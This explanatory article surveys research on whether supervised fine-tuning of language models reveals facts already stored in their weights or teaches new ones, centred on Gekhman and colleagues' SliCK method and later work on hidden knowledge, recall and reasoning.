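# Fine-tuning language models on unfamiliar facts: does it reveal knowledge or confer it?

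## What is the difference between revealing and conferring knowledge, and why test it with facts?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model in stages, starting with pretraining, which takes longest. During pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and at each step the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. The weights come to encode facts as a by-product, because a model cannot reliably complete "The capital of Belgium is" unless its weights link Belgium to Brussels.

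A freshly pretrained model may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because either can follow a question in ordinary text (Goldberg 2023, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). This makes the model awkward to use, so developers train it further on a much smaller dataset, a stage known as fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of prompts paired with the desired answers, and developers train the model to predict those answers.

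One pass through that dataset is an epoch, and training usually runs for several. Training accuracy is the share of the dataset's questions that the model answers correctly, and it tends to rise with every epoch. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained one of Google's PaLM 2 models for 50 epochs, by which point it reproduced every answer in its training set. A perfect training score shows only that the model can repeat the dataset, so to learn more, researchers test it on questions they kept out of training.

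Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that its weights let it produce the fact without consulting a document. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared this to a student taking a closed-book exam and named the task closed-book question answering. They took T5, a Google model pretrained to fill gaps in web text, fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs, and then tested it on questions without any supporting documents. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries, accuracy rose from 25.9% for a version with 220 million weights to 32.6% for one with 11 billion. On quiz questions it rose from 23.8% to 42.3%. They treated these scores as a measure of how much knowledge each model had stored.

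When a model's weights do not hold the answer to a question, the model often produces one anyway. A false answer stated as fact is called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They trace many such errors to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a person's birthday only once, or never, has little basis for an answer. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Because models hallucinate before any fine-tuning, a study of how much hallucination fine-tuning adds has to compare the same model before and after.

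### One score, two explanations

Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 35 after. The gain could have come about in two ways, and the score would be the same for both. Fine-tuning revealed knowledge (researchers also say "elicited") if the model's weights already held the 15 additional answers and training only got it to produce them when asked. It conferred knowledge, or taught it, if the weights did not hold those answers and the fine-tuning data put them there.

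This problem affected the closed-book results for T5. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 Natural Questions test questions by hand and found that about a third had a near-duplicate in the training set. For example, the test set asked who plays Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie*, and the training set asked who does Max's voice. The strongest T5 model scored 36.6% overall, 77.2% on the near-duplicates, and 9.4% on questions whose answers appeared nowhere in the training set. BART, a smaller model, scored 67.6% and 0.8% on the same two groups. Lewis and colleagues also built a program that copied the answer to the most similar training question, and it matched BART's overall score.

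BART's score, which seemed to measure what the model learned in pretraining, therefore mostly reflected the fine-tuning data. The result for T5 is less clear. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are rarer among the questions without overlap, so the 9.4% probably understates what T5 had stored.

The same doubt applies to any gain from fine-tuning, whether in trivia, translation or chemistry. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and that training can raise both scores. They think the difference matters for safety because someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, whereas an ability that training must build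 from nothing is harder to obtain, and the difficulty is more predictable.

The type of training also doesn't determine whether it reveals knowledge or confers it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example) can do either. They say training reveals a behaviour if the pretrained model could already produce it within a realistic number of tries, and confers it otherwise. The limit on tries matters because a language model gives almost every string of words some probability above zero, so with unlimited tries it could produce nearly any answer. What it means for a model to have a capability is also a philosophical question, but the experiments began with a much narrower one.

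### Why isolated facts make a cleaner test

Gekhman and colleagues used questions like "Where is Benedict located?" in their experiments. The expected answer is Hubbard County, in Minnesota. Before fine-tuning, PaLM 2 never gave the right answer in repeated attempts. Its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

A model could know a lot about American geography, including where Hubbard County is, and still be unable to work out by reasoning that a place called Benedict lies in it. It could only learn this from a text in the pretraining corpus or from the fine-tuning data. If the model never gives the answer before fine-tuning, and gives it after training on that question and answer, the natural conclusion is that training conferred the fact.

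Learning where Benedict is doesn't help a model answer who founded Science of Mind, another question in the same dataset. Gekhman and colleagues kept the training facts and the test facts separate, so their model's correct answers to test questions had to come from pretraining. If accuracy on the test facts changes during fine-tuning, the model has become better or worse at producing facts it learned in pretraining.

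*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. An arbitrary fact, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, is one that no rule determines. A systematic fact, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, follows from a rule, so a model that has learned the rule can correctly answer cases it has never seen.

Skills behave like systematic facts, which makes it hard to use them to tell revealing knowledge from conferring it. An example of long addition shows the procedure for doing every other sum. If a model fine-tuned on a few hundred sums does well on new ones, it may have learned the procedure from the examples, or it may have already known the procedure and only needed fine-tuning to bring it out. Testing on new questions, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not separate the two explanations, because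 the procedure carries over to new questions in both cases.

A reader raised a case of this kind in the comments under Goldberg's essay. According to the reader, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in a talk that a model could add two 40-digit numbers but made mistakes when one had 40 digits and the other 25, and that Khan Academy, an educational non-profit, fine-tuned the model to do arithmetic correctly. The reader was unsure what to make of this, and a better score could not have shown whether the training taught the model to add or brought out an ability it already had.

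Facts are not perfectly isolated, so a model can guess an answer from the sound of a name or from which answers turn up often. Lewis and colleagues found that BART got 10.2% of questions right when the question was new but its answer had appeared somewhere in the training set, against 0.8% when the answer was new as well. Some of the 10.2% is probably stored knowledge, and some may be the habit of choosing among familiar answers. A lucky guess is less likely on a question with hundreds of possible answers, like the one about Benedict, than on one about which continent a country is on.

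### The conjecture that fine-tuning teaches models to make things up

Two ideas were in circulation before anyone ran the controlled experiments. The older one goes back at least to 2021, when the AI researcher Leo Gao published a short post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations by people, and supervised fine-tuning is a form of it. Gao's worry concerned demonstrators who know more than the model does. Such a person acts on some piece of information, call it *h*, that the model lacks. The model has to imitate the action *x* all the same, and the best it can do is to average over what *h* might have been:

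P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) · P(h)

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a value of *h* and then acting as confidently as if the model had observed it. A well-informed person seldom asks for information, so a model that copies that person will seldom ask either, even though it needs to. Gao stressed that nothing in the model's output marks where it guessed.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the idea its best-known form in a 2023 talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder. He described the pretrained model as containing a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that looks up answers in it. If a fine-tuning example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to report what is there. If an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph doesn't contain *Solo*, the model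 learns to make up an answer, even though the answer in the dataset is true.

In April 2023 Goldberg, who credited the talk, described two things that can happen when a model is trained on a question it cannot answer. It may simply memorise that one question and answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but useless. Or it may generalise, learning to give a confident answer whether or not its weights contain one. The conjecture therefore predicts damage on questions that the fine-tuning data never mentioned, and this prediction can be tested. Goldberg concluded that truthful models require reinforcement learning, in which invented answers earn low scores.

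Readers objected in the comments below the essay. One thought the argument applied only to training that adjusts a model's last few layers and leaves the stored facts unchanged. If fine-tuning changes all the weights, this reader argued, it also adds *Solo* to the graph, much as more pretraining would, and nobody supposes that pretraining on true sentences teaches a model to lie. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where models with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the pretrained models and those trained with reinforcement learning. A third replied that the figure averaged over model sizes and that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. The first objection is more serious. It depends on whether fine-tuning writes a new fact into the weights as readily as pretraining does, which nobody in the thread had measured.

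### The hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly teaches style

The other idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* in May 2023. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment (here meaning the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant) teaches it which format to use when it talks to people.

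For evidence, they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMa, a model with 65 billion weights, on only 1,000 examples to produce LIMA. They picked 750 of the examples from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves. Then they gave 300 test prompts to LIMA and several commercial systems and asked crowd workers which response they preferred. The workers judged LIMA's response equal to or better than that of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, in 43% of cases. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. The inference is that pretraining must have supplied the information needed to plan holidays and speculate about alternate history, because a thousand examples cannot contain it.

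That inference seems sound, but the test favored the hypothesis, because crowd workers comparing chat replies reward tone and layout, which are what the hypothesis says fine-tuning teaches. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) raises this objection and asks whether a model can take in new knowledge after pretraining, which the LIMA experiment was not designed to test. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to isolate the superficial part of alignment, add it alone to a pretrained model, and compare the result with the fully aligned version. The superficial part accounted for much of the gain, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but not all of it.

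Part of the trouble is that "knowledge" and "format" are loose words. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a count of bits. Let C(T_δ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, and C(T_δ | θ) the length of the shortest one that may also use a model's weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is then the difference:

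I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The hypothesis is then that for many useful tasks the first length is large and the second is small. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers wrote short programs and added up the size of the code and any examples, weights or prompts it carried, which gives an upper limit. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Unfamiliar facts should need longer programs. If a model lacks a thousand unrelated facts, its weights do little to shorten the list, so the program has to contain nearly all of it.

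Gekhman and colleagues found evidence that the hypothesis goes too far even for familiar facts. They fine-tuned copies of one model on equally large sets of questions in the same format. The copy trained only on facts that the original model already got right every time answered 40.5% of the test questions correctly, while the copy trained on facts that it got right only some of the time answered 43.6%. Since the format was the same in both sets, style cannot explain the gap, and they concluded that fine-tuning also affects how well a model can use the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

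Someone who holds the superficial alignment hypothesis would expect a fine-tuning example about Benedict to teach a model how to answer questions about places but add little to its knowledge. Schulman and Goldberg would expect the example to make the model more likely to invent locations for other towns. Testing either expectation requires first establishing which facts the model already knows, which Gekhman and colleagues did by asking it each question many times before fine-tuning.

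## How can one tell whether a model already knows a fact?

Asking a question once is a poor test, because a language model's answer can vary between attempts. Gekhman and colleagues note that the answer can depend on which solved examples researchers put before the question to show a pretrained model the format. The software that turns the model's probabilities into text may also choose words partly at random. Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), therefore estimates how often the model answers each question correctly over many prompts and many attempts.

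Gekhman and colleagues used real facts, so they had to find out which ones the model lacked. They considered invented facts, which no model can already know, but decided against them. If both the name in the question and the answer are invented, the model has never seen the name, whereas most gaps in a model's knowledge concern names it has seen. A model may have seen text about Barack Obama, for example, without learning where he was born. If the name is real and only the answer is invented (Obama was born in London, say), training on the example may overwrite a fact instead of filling a gap.

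### Ten prompts and 170 answers

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset based on Wikidata, an online database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the subject Paris, the relation "located in" and the object France become the question "Where is Paris located?" For each question, Gekhman and colleagues assembled ten prompts, each opening with a different set of four solved questions about the same relation. One prompt gave the occupations of four people, including the film director Nicolas Roeg and the philosopher Maurice Blondel, and then asked what kind of work Ron Konopka does (he was a geneticist).

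Gekhman and colleagues collected 17 answers to each prompt. One was the greedy answer, for which the software always takes the most probable next fragment of text, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. For the other 16, the software drew each fragment at random, favouring probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. At 0 the choice is greedy, and at 1 it follows the model's own probabilities. They used 0.5. Ten prompts gave 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones. The whole dataset took more than 15 million runs of the model.

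From these counts they estimated P_Correct(q, a; M, T), the probability that model M gives the correct answer a to question q at temperature T when the examples in the prompt are chosen at random:

P_Correct(q, a; M, T = 0) ≈ correct greedy answers / 10

P_Correct(q, a; M, T > 0) ≈ correct sampled answers / 160

The two estimates sort every question into one of four categories.

| Category | Correct greedy answers | Correct sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
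|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all 10 | any number | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none | at least 1 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | none | none | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

When PaLM 2 was asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, its greedy answers included both the correct one, Punta Gorda, and the national capital, Belmopan. For Scott McGrew's occupation, the greedy answers included film director and actor, and the correct answer, journalist, appeared only among the sampled ones. The first three categories make up Known, so one correct answer in 170 is enough to classify a question as Known. Gekhman and colleagues justify this generous rule by arguing that a model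 that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact.

The shares vary widely with the kind of question. Among training questions about which country something is in, 56% were HighlyKnown and 5% Unknown. Among those about where somebody was educated, 3% were HighlyKnown and 54% Unknown.

### How good are the labels?

Nobody has an independent record of what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues checked their labels indirectly. If the model lacked the facts labelled Unknown, it should still fail on them after fine-tuning on other facts. They fine-tuned five copies of the model on different mixtures of categories, and no copy correctly answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions. With training stopped at its best point, the copies correctly answered at least 95% of the HighlyKnown questions. They conclude that at most about 3% of the Unknown labels are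 wrong.

That conclusion depends on fine-tuning being good at bringing out stored facts. If the weights hold a fact that neither prompting nor fine-tuning on other facts can bring out, the model will keep failing the question, and the label will pass the check even though it is wrong. The 3.2% is better read as evidence that the labels predict the model's answers very well.

Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with a more direct method, which shows the model a question with its correct answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability the model gives to "true" is called P(True). They tried every possible cut-off, labelling the questions below it Unknown. When both methods labelled the same share of questions Unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of those labelled by P(True) than of those labelled by SliCK. They describe this comparison as preliminary.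 SliCK's labels also got worse when they used fewer than ten prompts.

Evidence from biology supports the idea that a model has some knowledge of a fact if even one of its many sampled answers is correct. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do. Before training, they sampled answers at a high temperature and noted whether the correct identifier ever appeared. They also kept some terms out of the training data. The model at first got 379 of these held-out terms wrong, but it answered 5.8% of them correctly at some point during 20 epochs of training. It was more likely to do so for terms whose identifier had appeared in the earlier sampling and for terms with popular identifiers.

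### How sampling can mislabel a fact

A model that gives the right answer only rarely may not give it in 160 attempts. If the attempts are independent and each is correct with probability p, the chance of missing the fact entirely is

P(miss) = (1 − p)^160

A fact that the model gets right 1% of the time has about a 20% chance of being classified as Unknown, and one that it gets right 0.1% of the time has about an 85% chance. So if there are many facts that a model can produce only rarely, a good part of them will be classified as Unknown.

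The attempts are also not independent, since 16 of them share each prompt. Suppose that only one prompt in twenty can elicit a certain fact, and that the model gives it 20% of the time under such a prompt. Averaged over prompts, the model is still right 1% of the time. But there is a 60% chance that none of the ten prompts can elicit the fact, and the overall chance of missing it rises from 20% to about 61%. The number of prompts therefore matters more than the number of answers to each, which fits the finding that SliCK's labels got worse with fewer prompts.

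*When to Trust Context* (2025) adapts SliCK to a smaller sample of 32 answers per question. At that sample size, a fact that the model gets right 1% of the time would be classified as Unknown about 72% of the time. The paper also moves the category boundaries, so that a question counts as HighlyKnown if at least 85% of the sampled answers are correct. Two papers can therefore use the same four category names for different sets of facts.

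A simpler check, also common, is to quiz the model before fine-tuning. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) asked six pretrained models 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. The models scored between 3.8% and 6.0%, and larger ones did no better than smaller ones, so the paper concluded that the facts were new to them. An average this low shows that the models can't easily recall most of the facts, but it doesn't show which individual facts are new. For the experiments that tracked single facts, the paper discarded every fact that the model already answered correctly.

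Grading is another source of error. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the dataset's answer exactly. When they read 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were plainly wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were right but more or less specific than the dataset's answer. Such grading errors can occur repeatedly on the same question. If a model answered "Minnesota" every time to the question about Benedict, it would be right in a looser sense, but the question would still be classified as Unknown.

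The generous rule for Known creates the opposite problem, because it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. There are roughly 200 countries, so a model that picked one at random in each of 160 attempts would name the right one at least once about 55% of the time, and the question would be classed as WeaklyKnown. Real guesses are better than random ones, and lucky guesses must explain some of the reason that only 5% of country questions are Unknown, compared with 54% of education questions.

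### Facts that a model ranks first but never gives

Even perfect sampling would measure only what a model generates. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) acknowledges that a model may know a fact it doesn't generate, but treats such facts as unknown when choosing fine-tuning data. This is a reasonable shortcut if such facts are rare. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues tried to measure how common they are.

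They began with a definition that does not depend on what the model happens to say. Take a question, a set of correct answers (there may be several, such as "NYC" and "New York City") and a set of plausible wrong ones. Then take any method of scoring answers that uses the model. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that scoring method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

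K = (pairs in which the correct answer outscores the wrong one) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

If K equals 1, every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and they say that the model knows the fact fully.

Scoring methods are either external or internal. External methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to text, such as the probability of producing the answer, or P(True). Internal methods may also use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its output. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a margin too large to be chance.

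Their internal method was a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input and estimates whether the answer the model has just processed is correct. They trained it on 2,000 questions that the model could answer, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one that the model had produced at a high temperature. They left out unfamiliar questions because a probe trained on both kinds might learn only to detect whether a question is familiar to the model, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question. None of the 2,000 questions appeared in the test.

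The test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. The test covered three models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3 from Meta, Gemma 2 from Google, and one from the French company Mistral. For each question the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model grade them.

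One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. "Volvo Buses" never came up in 1,000 attempts. The researchers compared two correct answers with four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The probability of producing each answer was higher for the correct answer in three of the pairs, and P(True) was higher for it in five. The probe scored the correct answer higher in all eight and ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

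Across all combinations of model and relation, the probe gave a higher K than any external method, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external method, although it did poorly against SliCK in the earlier comparison. In this test it had to rank several answers to one question, whereas in the earlier one it had to separate questions that a fine-tuned model would answer from questions that it would not. The results can differ because a model can recognise an answer that it would never have produced.

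On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Yet on 9% of all questions, or about a sixth of those the models never got right, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. The model may have missed some of these answers only because they are rare, since an answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts. But SliCK, which makes only 160 attempts, would miss such an answer far more often.

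*Inside-Out* also supports the worry about exact matching. Exact matching found only 19% to 40% of the answers that the grader marked correct, depending on the relation. SliCK probably does better, because its four solved examples show the model how to phrase an answer, and the three models in *Inside-Out* had no examples.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives a reason for caution about probes. It found that when a model gives a false answer because it strongly associates that answer with the subject, its internal processing looks almost the same as when it correctly recalls a fact. Hidden states would then mostly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations, and reveal little about whether the answer is true. This would be a serious problem for a lie detector, but it matters less here, because the goal was to detect a stored association between the B58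 and Volvo Buses.

A harder problem is that a classifier may favor an answer because it looks right. It could learn that a company with "Volvo" in its name is a likely maker of a Volvo, or that a Polish-sounding author suits a Polish title. Such rules would raise the scores of correct answers without any knowledge of the particular fact. One way to check is to train a second probe on the hidden states of a different model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) did this for the related task of predicting whether a model will answer correctly, and found that on mathematical problems the other model's hidden states were as useful as the model's own. A similar comparison in *Inside-Out* would have helped to separate knowledge of a fact from a sense of what is plausible.

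### Facts that a model can complete but not recall

Probing needs access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely give to outsiders. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only a model's answers. They tried to recreate the conditions in which the model probably learned each fact. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most developers include in pretraining data.

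One passage introduces Love and Money, a Scottish band formed in Glasgow in 1985 by three former members of Friends Again "along with bassist", and stops there. A model that has stored the fact should continue with Bobby Paterson. A second version keeps the passage but ends with a direct question. The researchers then asked about the same fact without the passage, twice in each direction: who was the bassist that formed Love and Money with the three others, and which band did Bobby Paterson form with them? Every question got eight answers, and its grade g is the share of gradable answers that are correct. Their two definitions are:

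Encoded: g > 0.5 on at least one of the two questions that include the passage

Known: g > 0.5 on all four questions that do not

A model counts as encoding a fact if it reproduces the fact in at least one context, because that is evidence that the weights hold it. Knowing is a stricter test, because someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is asked. When a model encodes a fact but does not know it, the problem is recall.

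They tested 13 models, with and without reasoning (text that a model writes to itself before it answers). The table gives results for five of them.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
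| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The strongest models of the time encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. Size helped with encoding far more than with recall. The share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma to 23% in the largest, while the share it had encoded but could not recall grew.

Recall varied with the popularity of the source page and the order of the question. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the obscure ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed it. When the questions offered four answers to choose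 from, reversed questions were no harder for most models, which again suggests that models can recognise answers they don't produce.

The smallest Gemma completed only 14% of the facts, so the passage doesn't seem to give the answer away to any fluent model. Large models guess better, though, and a fact they guessed correctly more than half the time would count as encoded. Calderon and colleagues tried to limit guessing by rejecting facts that a reader could guess from the context and by switching reasoning off for the encoding questions. They also repeated the analysis with stricter thresholds, up to 99% correct, and the main results held. A bigger limitation is that the facts come from Wikipedia. Such facts are among those that models are most likely to have encountered, so the 95% to 98% figure doesn't carry over to facts in general.

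### Answers that appear only after reasoning

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. One would expect a smaller difference if reasoning worked mainly by deduction or lucky guesses. Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning mostly helps a model find what it has stored.

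Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in *Thinking to Recall*. They used three models in which reasoning can be switched on and off, so the weights stayed the same, and asked each question up to 100 times. They measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the first k. The share was higher with reasoning on, and the gap persisted, and often widened, as k increased. It would have shrunk if reasoning only made fairly likely answers likelier. On one dataset, reasoning nearly doubled the share for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Most of the questions needed no chain of deductions, and the few complex ones did not benefit more than the rest.

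Part of the gain from reasoning came from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on one dataset rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and on the other from 45.7% to 55.4%. Without reasoning, the model gave 2019 as the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With either real reasoning or filler, it gave the correct year, 2018. Very long filler stopped helping and eventually reduced accuracy.

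Filler never matched real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must matter too. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons about a factual question, it often lists related facts. It named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got the answer right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. Much of the improvement remained, an effect they call factual priming, and meaningless text of the same length did not produce it.

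Related facts help only if they are right. On one dataset, 41.4% of attempts whose reasoning contained only correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the other dataset, the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, so the tendency of hard questions to produce both false facts and wrong answers doesn't fully explain it.

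### Which labels would change

Gekhman and colleagues labelled PaLM 2's questions without any of these aids, so each of the later definitions would change some of the labels. If a fact counted as known whenever a probe ranked the right answer first, some facts would move out of Unknown. If the proportion from *Inside-Out* held for PaLM 2, about a sixth of the Unknown questions would move, or 6% of the whole dataset. This estimate is rough, because the models and questions were different and *Inside-Out* used more samples. The probe would also move some WeaklyKnown facts into Unknown, because a model with no preference for the right answer can still give it by luck once in 160 samples.

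WikiProfile's test of encoding would probably move more facts out of Unknown, since a passage is a much stronger cue than a bare question. Its test of knowing, however, is stricter than SliCK's. A model that gives the right answer in three of eight attempts fails this test, but one correct answer is enough for SliCK to count the fact as Known. Most WeaklyKnown facts and many MaybeKnown ones would therefore count as failures of recall. Even a HighlyKnown fact could count as one if the model always names Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District but cannot say which district has Punta Gorda as its capital. So the 25% to 33% of facts that the best models could not recall is not an estimate of the share that SliCK would label Unknown.

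Letting a model reason before it answers would move some facts from Unknown to Known, but would make the Known label harder to interpret, because a correct answer could then come from recall, deduction or a guess among several candidates the model has listed. Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2 without a reasoning stage, so this problem affects newer models more than their experiment.

For experiments that compare groups of facts, these errors are tolerable. Unknown facts are still much less likely to be in the weights than HighlyKnown ones. If some are there and behave like Known facts in training, they make the groups look more alike, so the real difference is probably larger than the measured one. For a single fact, the label is weaker evidence. When a fine-tuned model learns to say that Benedict is in Hubbard County, training may have conferred the fact or only revealed it. One could investigate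 by giving the original PaLM 2 the opening of an encyclopaedia entry on Benedict, stopping just before the county, and seeing whether the model names it. Gekhman and colleagues did not try this in 2024, and left the question of whether the weights still capture Unknown facts to later research.

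## Are unfamiliar facts learned more slowly than familiar ones?

Gekhman and colleagues sorted their questions into Known and Unknown, then trained one model on both kinds together. It learned the Unknown answers more slowly than the Known ones, and most later work on the subject starts from that result.

The model was the pretrained version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of PaLM 2's five sizes. The researchers randomly chose 12 of the 24 kinds of fact in EntityQuestions, such as where a person studied or which record label represents a musician, and dropped questions with more than one correct answer.

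Each training set had 6,142 questions, and only the share of Unknown ones varied. For each of the 12 kinds of question, the researchers counted how many fell into each of the four SliCK categories and took the smallest count. These smallest counts add up to 6,142, so a set could draw on a single category and still contain the same mixture of kinds. Without this precaution, a set with many Unknown questions would also have had many about education, which are Unknown more often than most, and slow learning might have been due to the subject matter.

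Training adjusted all of the model's weights, using 128 questions for each adjustment, and one epoch took 48 adjustments. After every epoch, Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy on a development set, a separate collection of questions for monitoring training. Developers often stop training when this accuracy peaks, which is called early stopping. Accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, but the researchers continued every run to 50 epochs to see what happened next.

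### Ten epochs and fifty epochs

In one run, half of the training questions were Known and half Unknown. When accuracy on the development set peaked, the model had fitted most of the Known questions but only a small part of the Unknown ones. It spent much of the remaining training on the Unknown questions, and by epoch 50 it answered every training question correctly. The same pattern appeared in every mixture of Known and Unknown questions. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that models from Alibaba and Meta also fitted the Known facts first, within one or two epochs, and the Unknown ones later.

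Fine-tuning can teach a model new answers if it runs for long enough. The copy of PaLM 2 trained only on Unknown questions eventually answered all 6,142 of them. Since training on other questions barely helped the model answer an Unknown one, it must have learned nearly all of these answers from its training examples.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models "struggle" to learn new facts through fine-tuning and mostly learn to express what they already know. A footnote explains that "struggle" means only that the model converges slowly. Their conclusion fits a run that stops when development accuracy peaks, as most practical runs would. Such a run draws out much of what the model already knows but teaches it little. A run five or ten times longer also teaches it thousands of new answers.

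### How much a head start is worth

Familiarity is a matter of degree, and the speed of learning varies with it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* includes an experiment on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs of disease. Each term has an arbitrary code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. The researchers fine-tuned a Meta model with 8 billion weights on 800 term-code pairs, of which it had given the right code for only 22 before training. As with the Gene Ontology terms, they sampled 50 answers per term at temperature 1 before fine-tuning, and counted a code as latent knowledge if it came up at least once.

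| Share of the 50 samples with the right code | Average time to learn the code |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 1.0 epochs |
| Above zero but under 10% | 3.4 epochs |
| None | 11.4 epochs |

The model learned almost all the codes it had latent knowledge of. It still hadn't learned about 30% of the others when training ended after 20 epochs, so 11.4 epochs probably understates how long an unfamiliar code takes to learn. The model also learned codes faster if they appear more often in the medical literature, but how often the literature mentions the term itself, such as "ataxia", made no clear difference.

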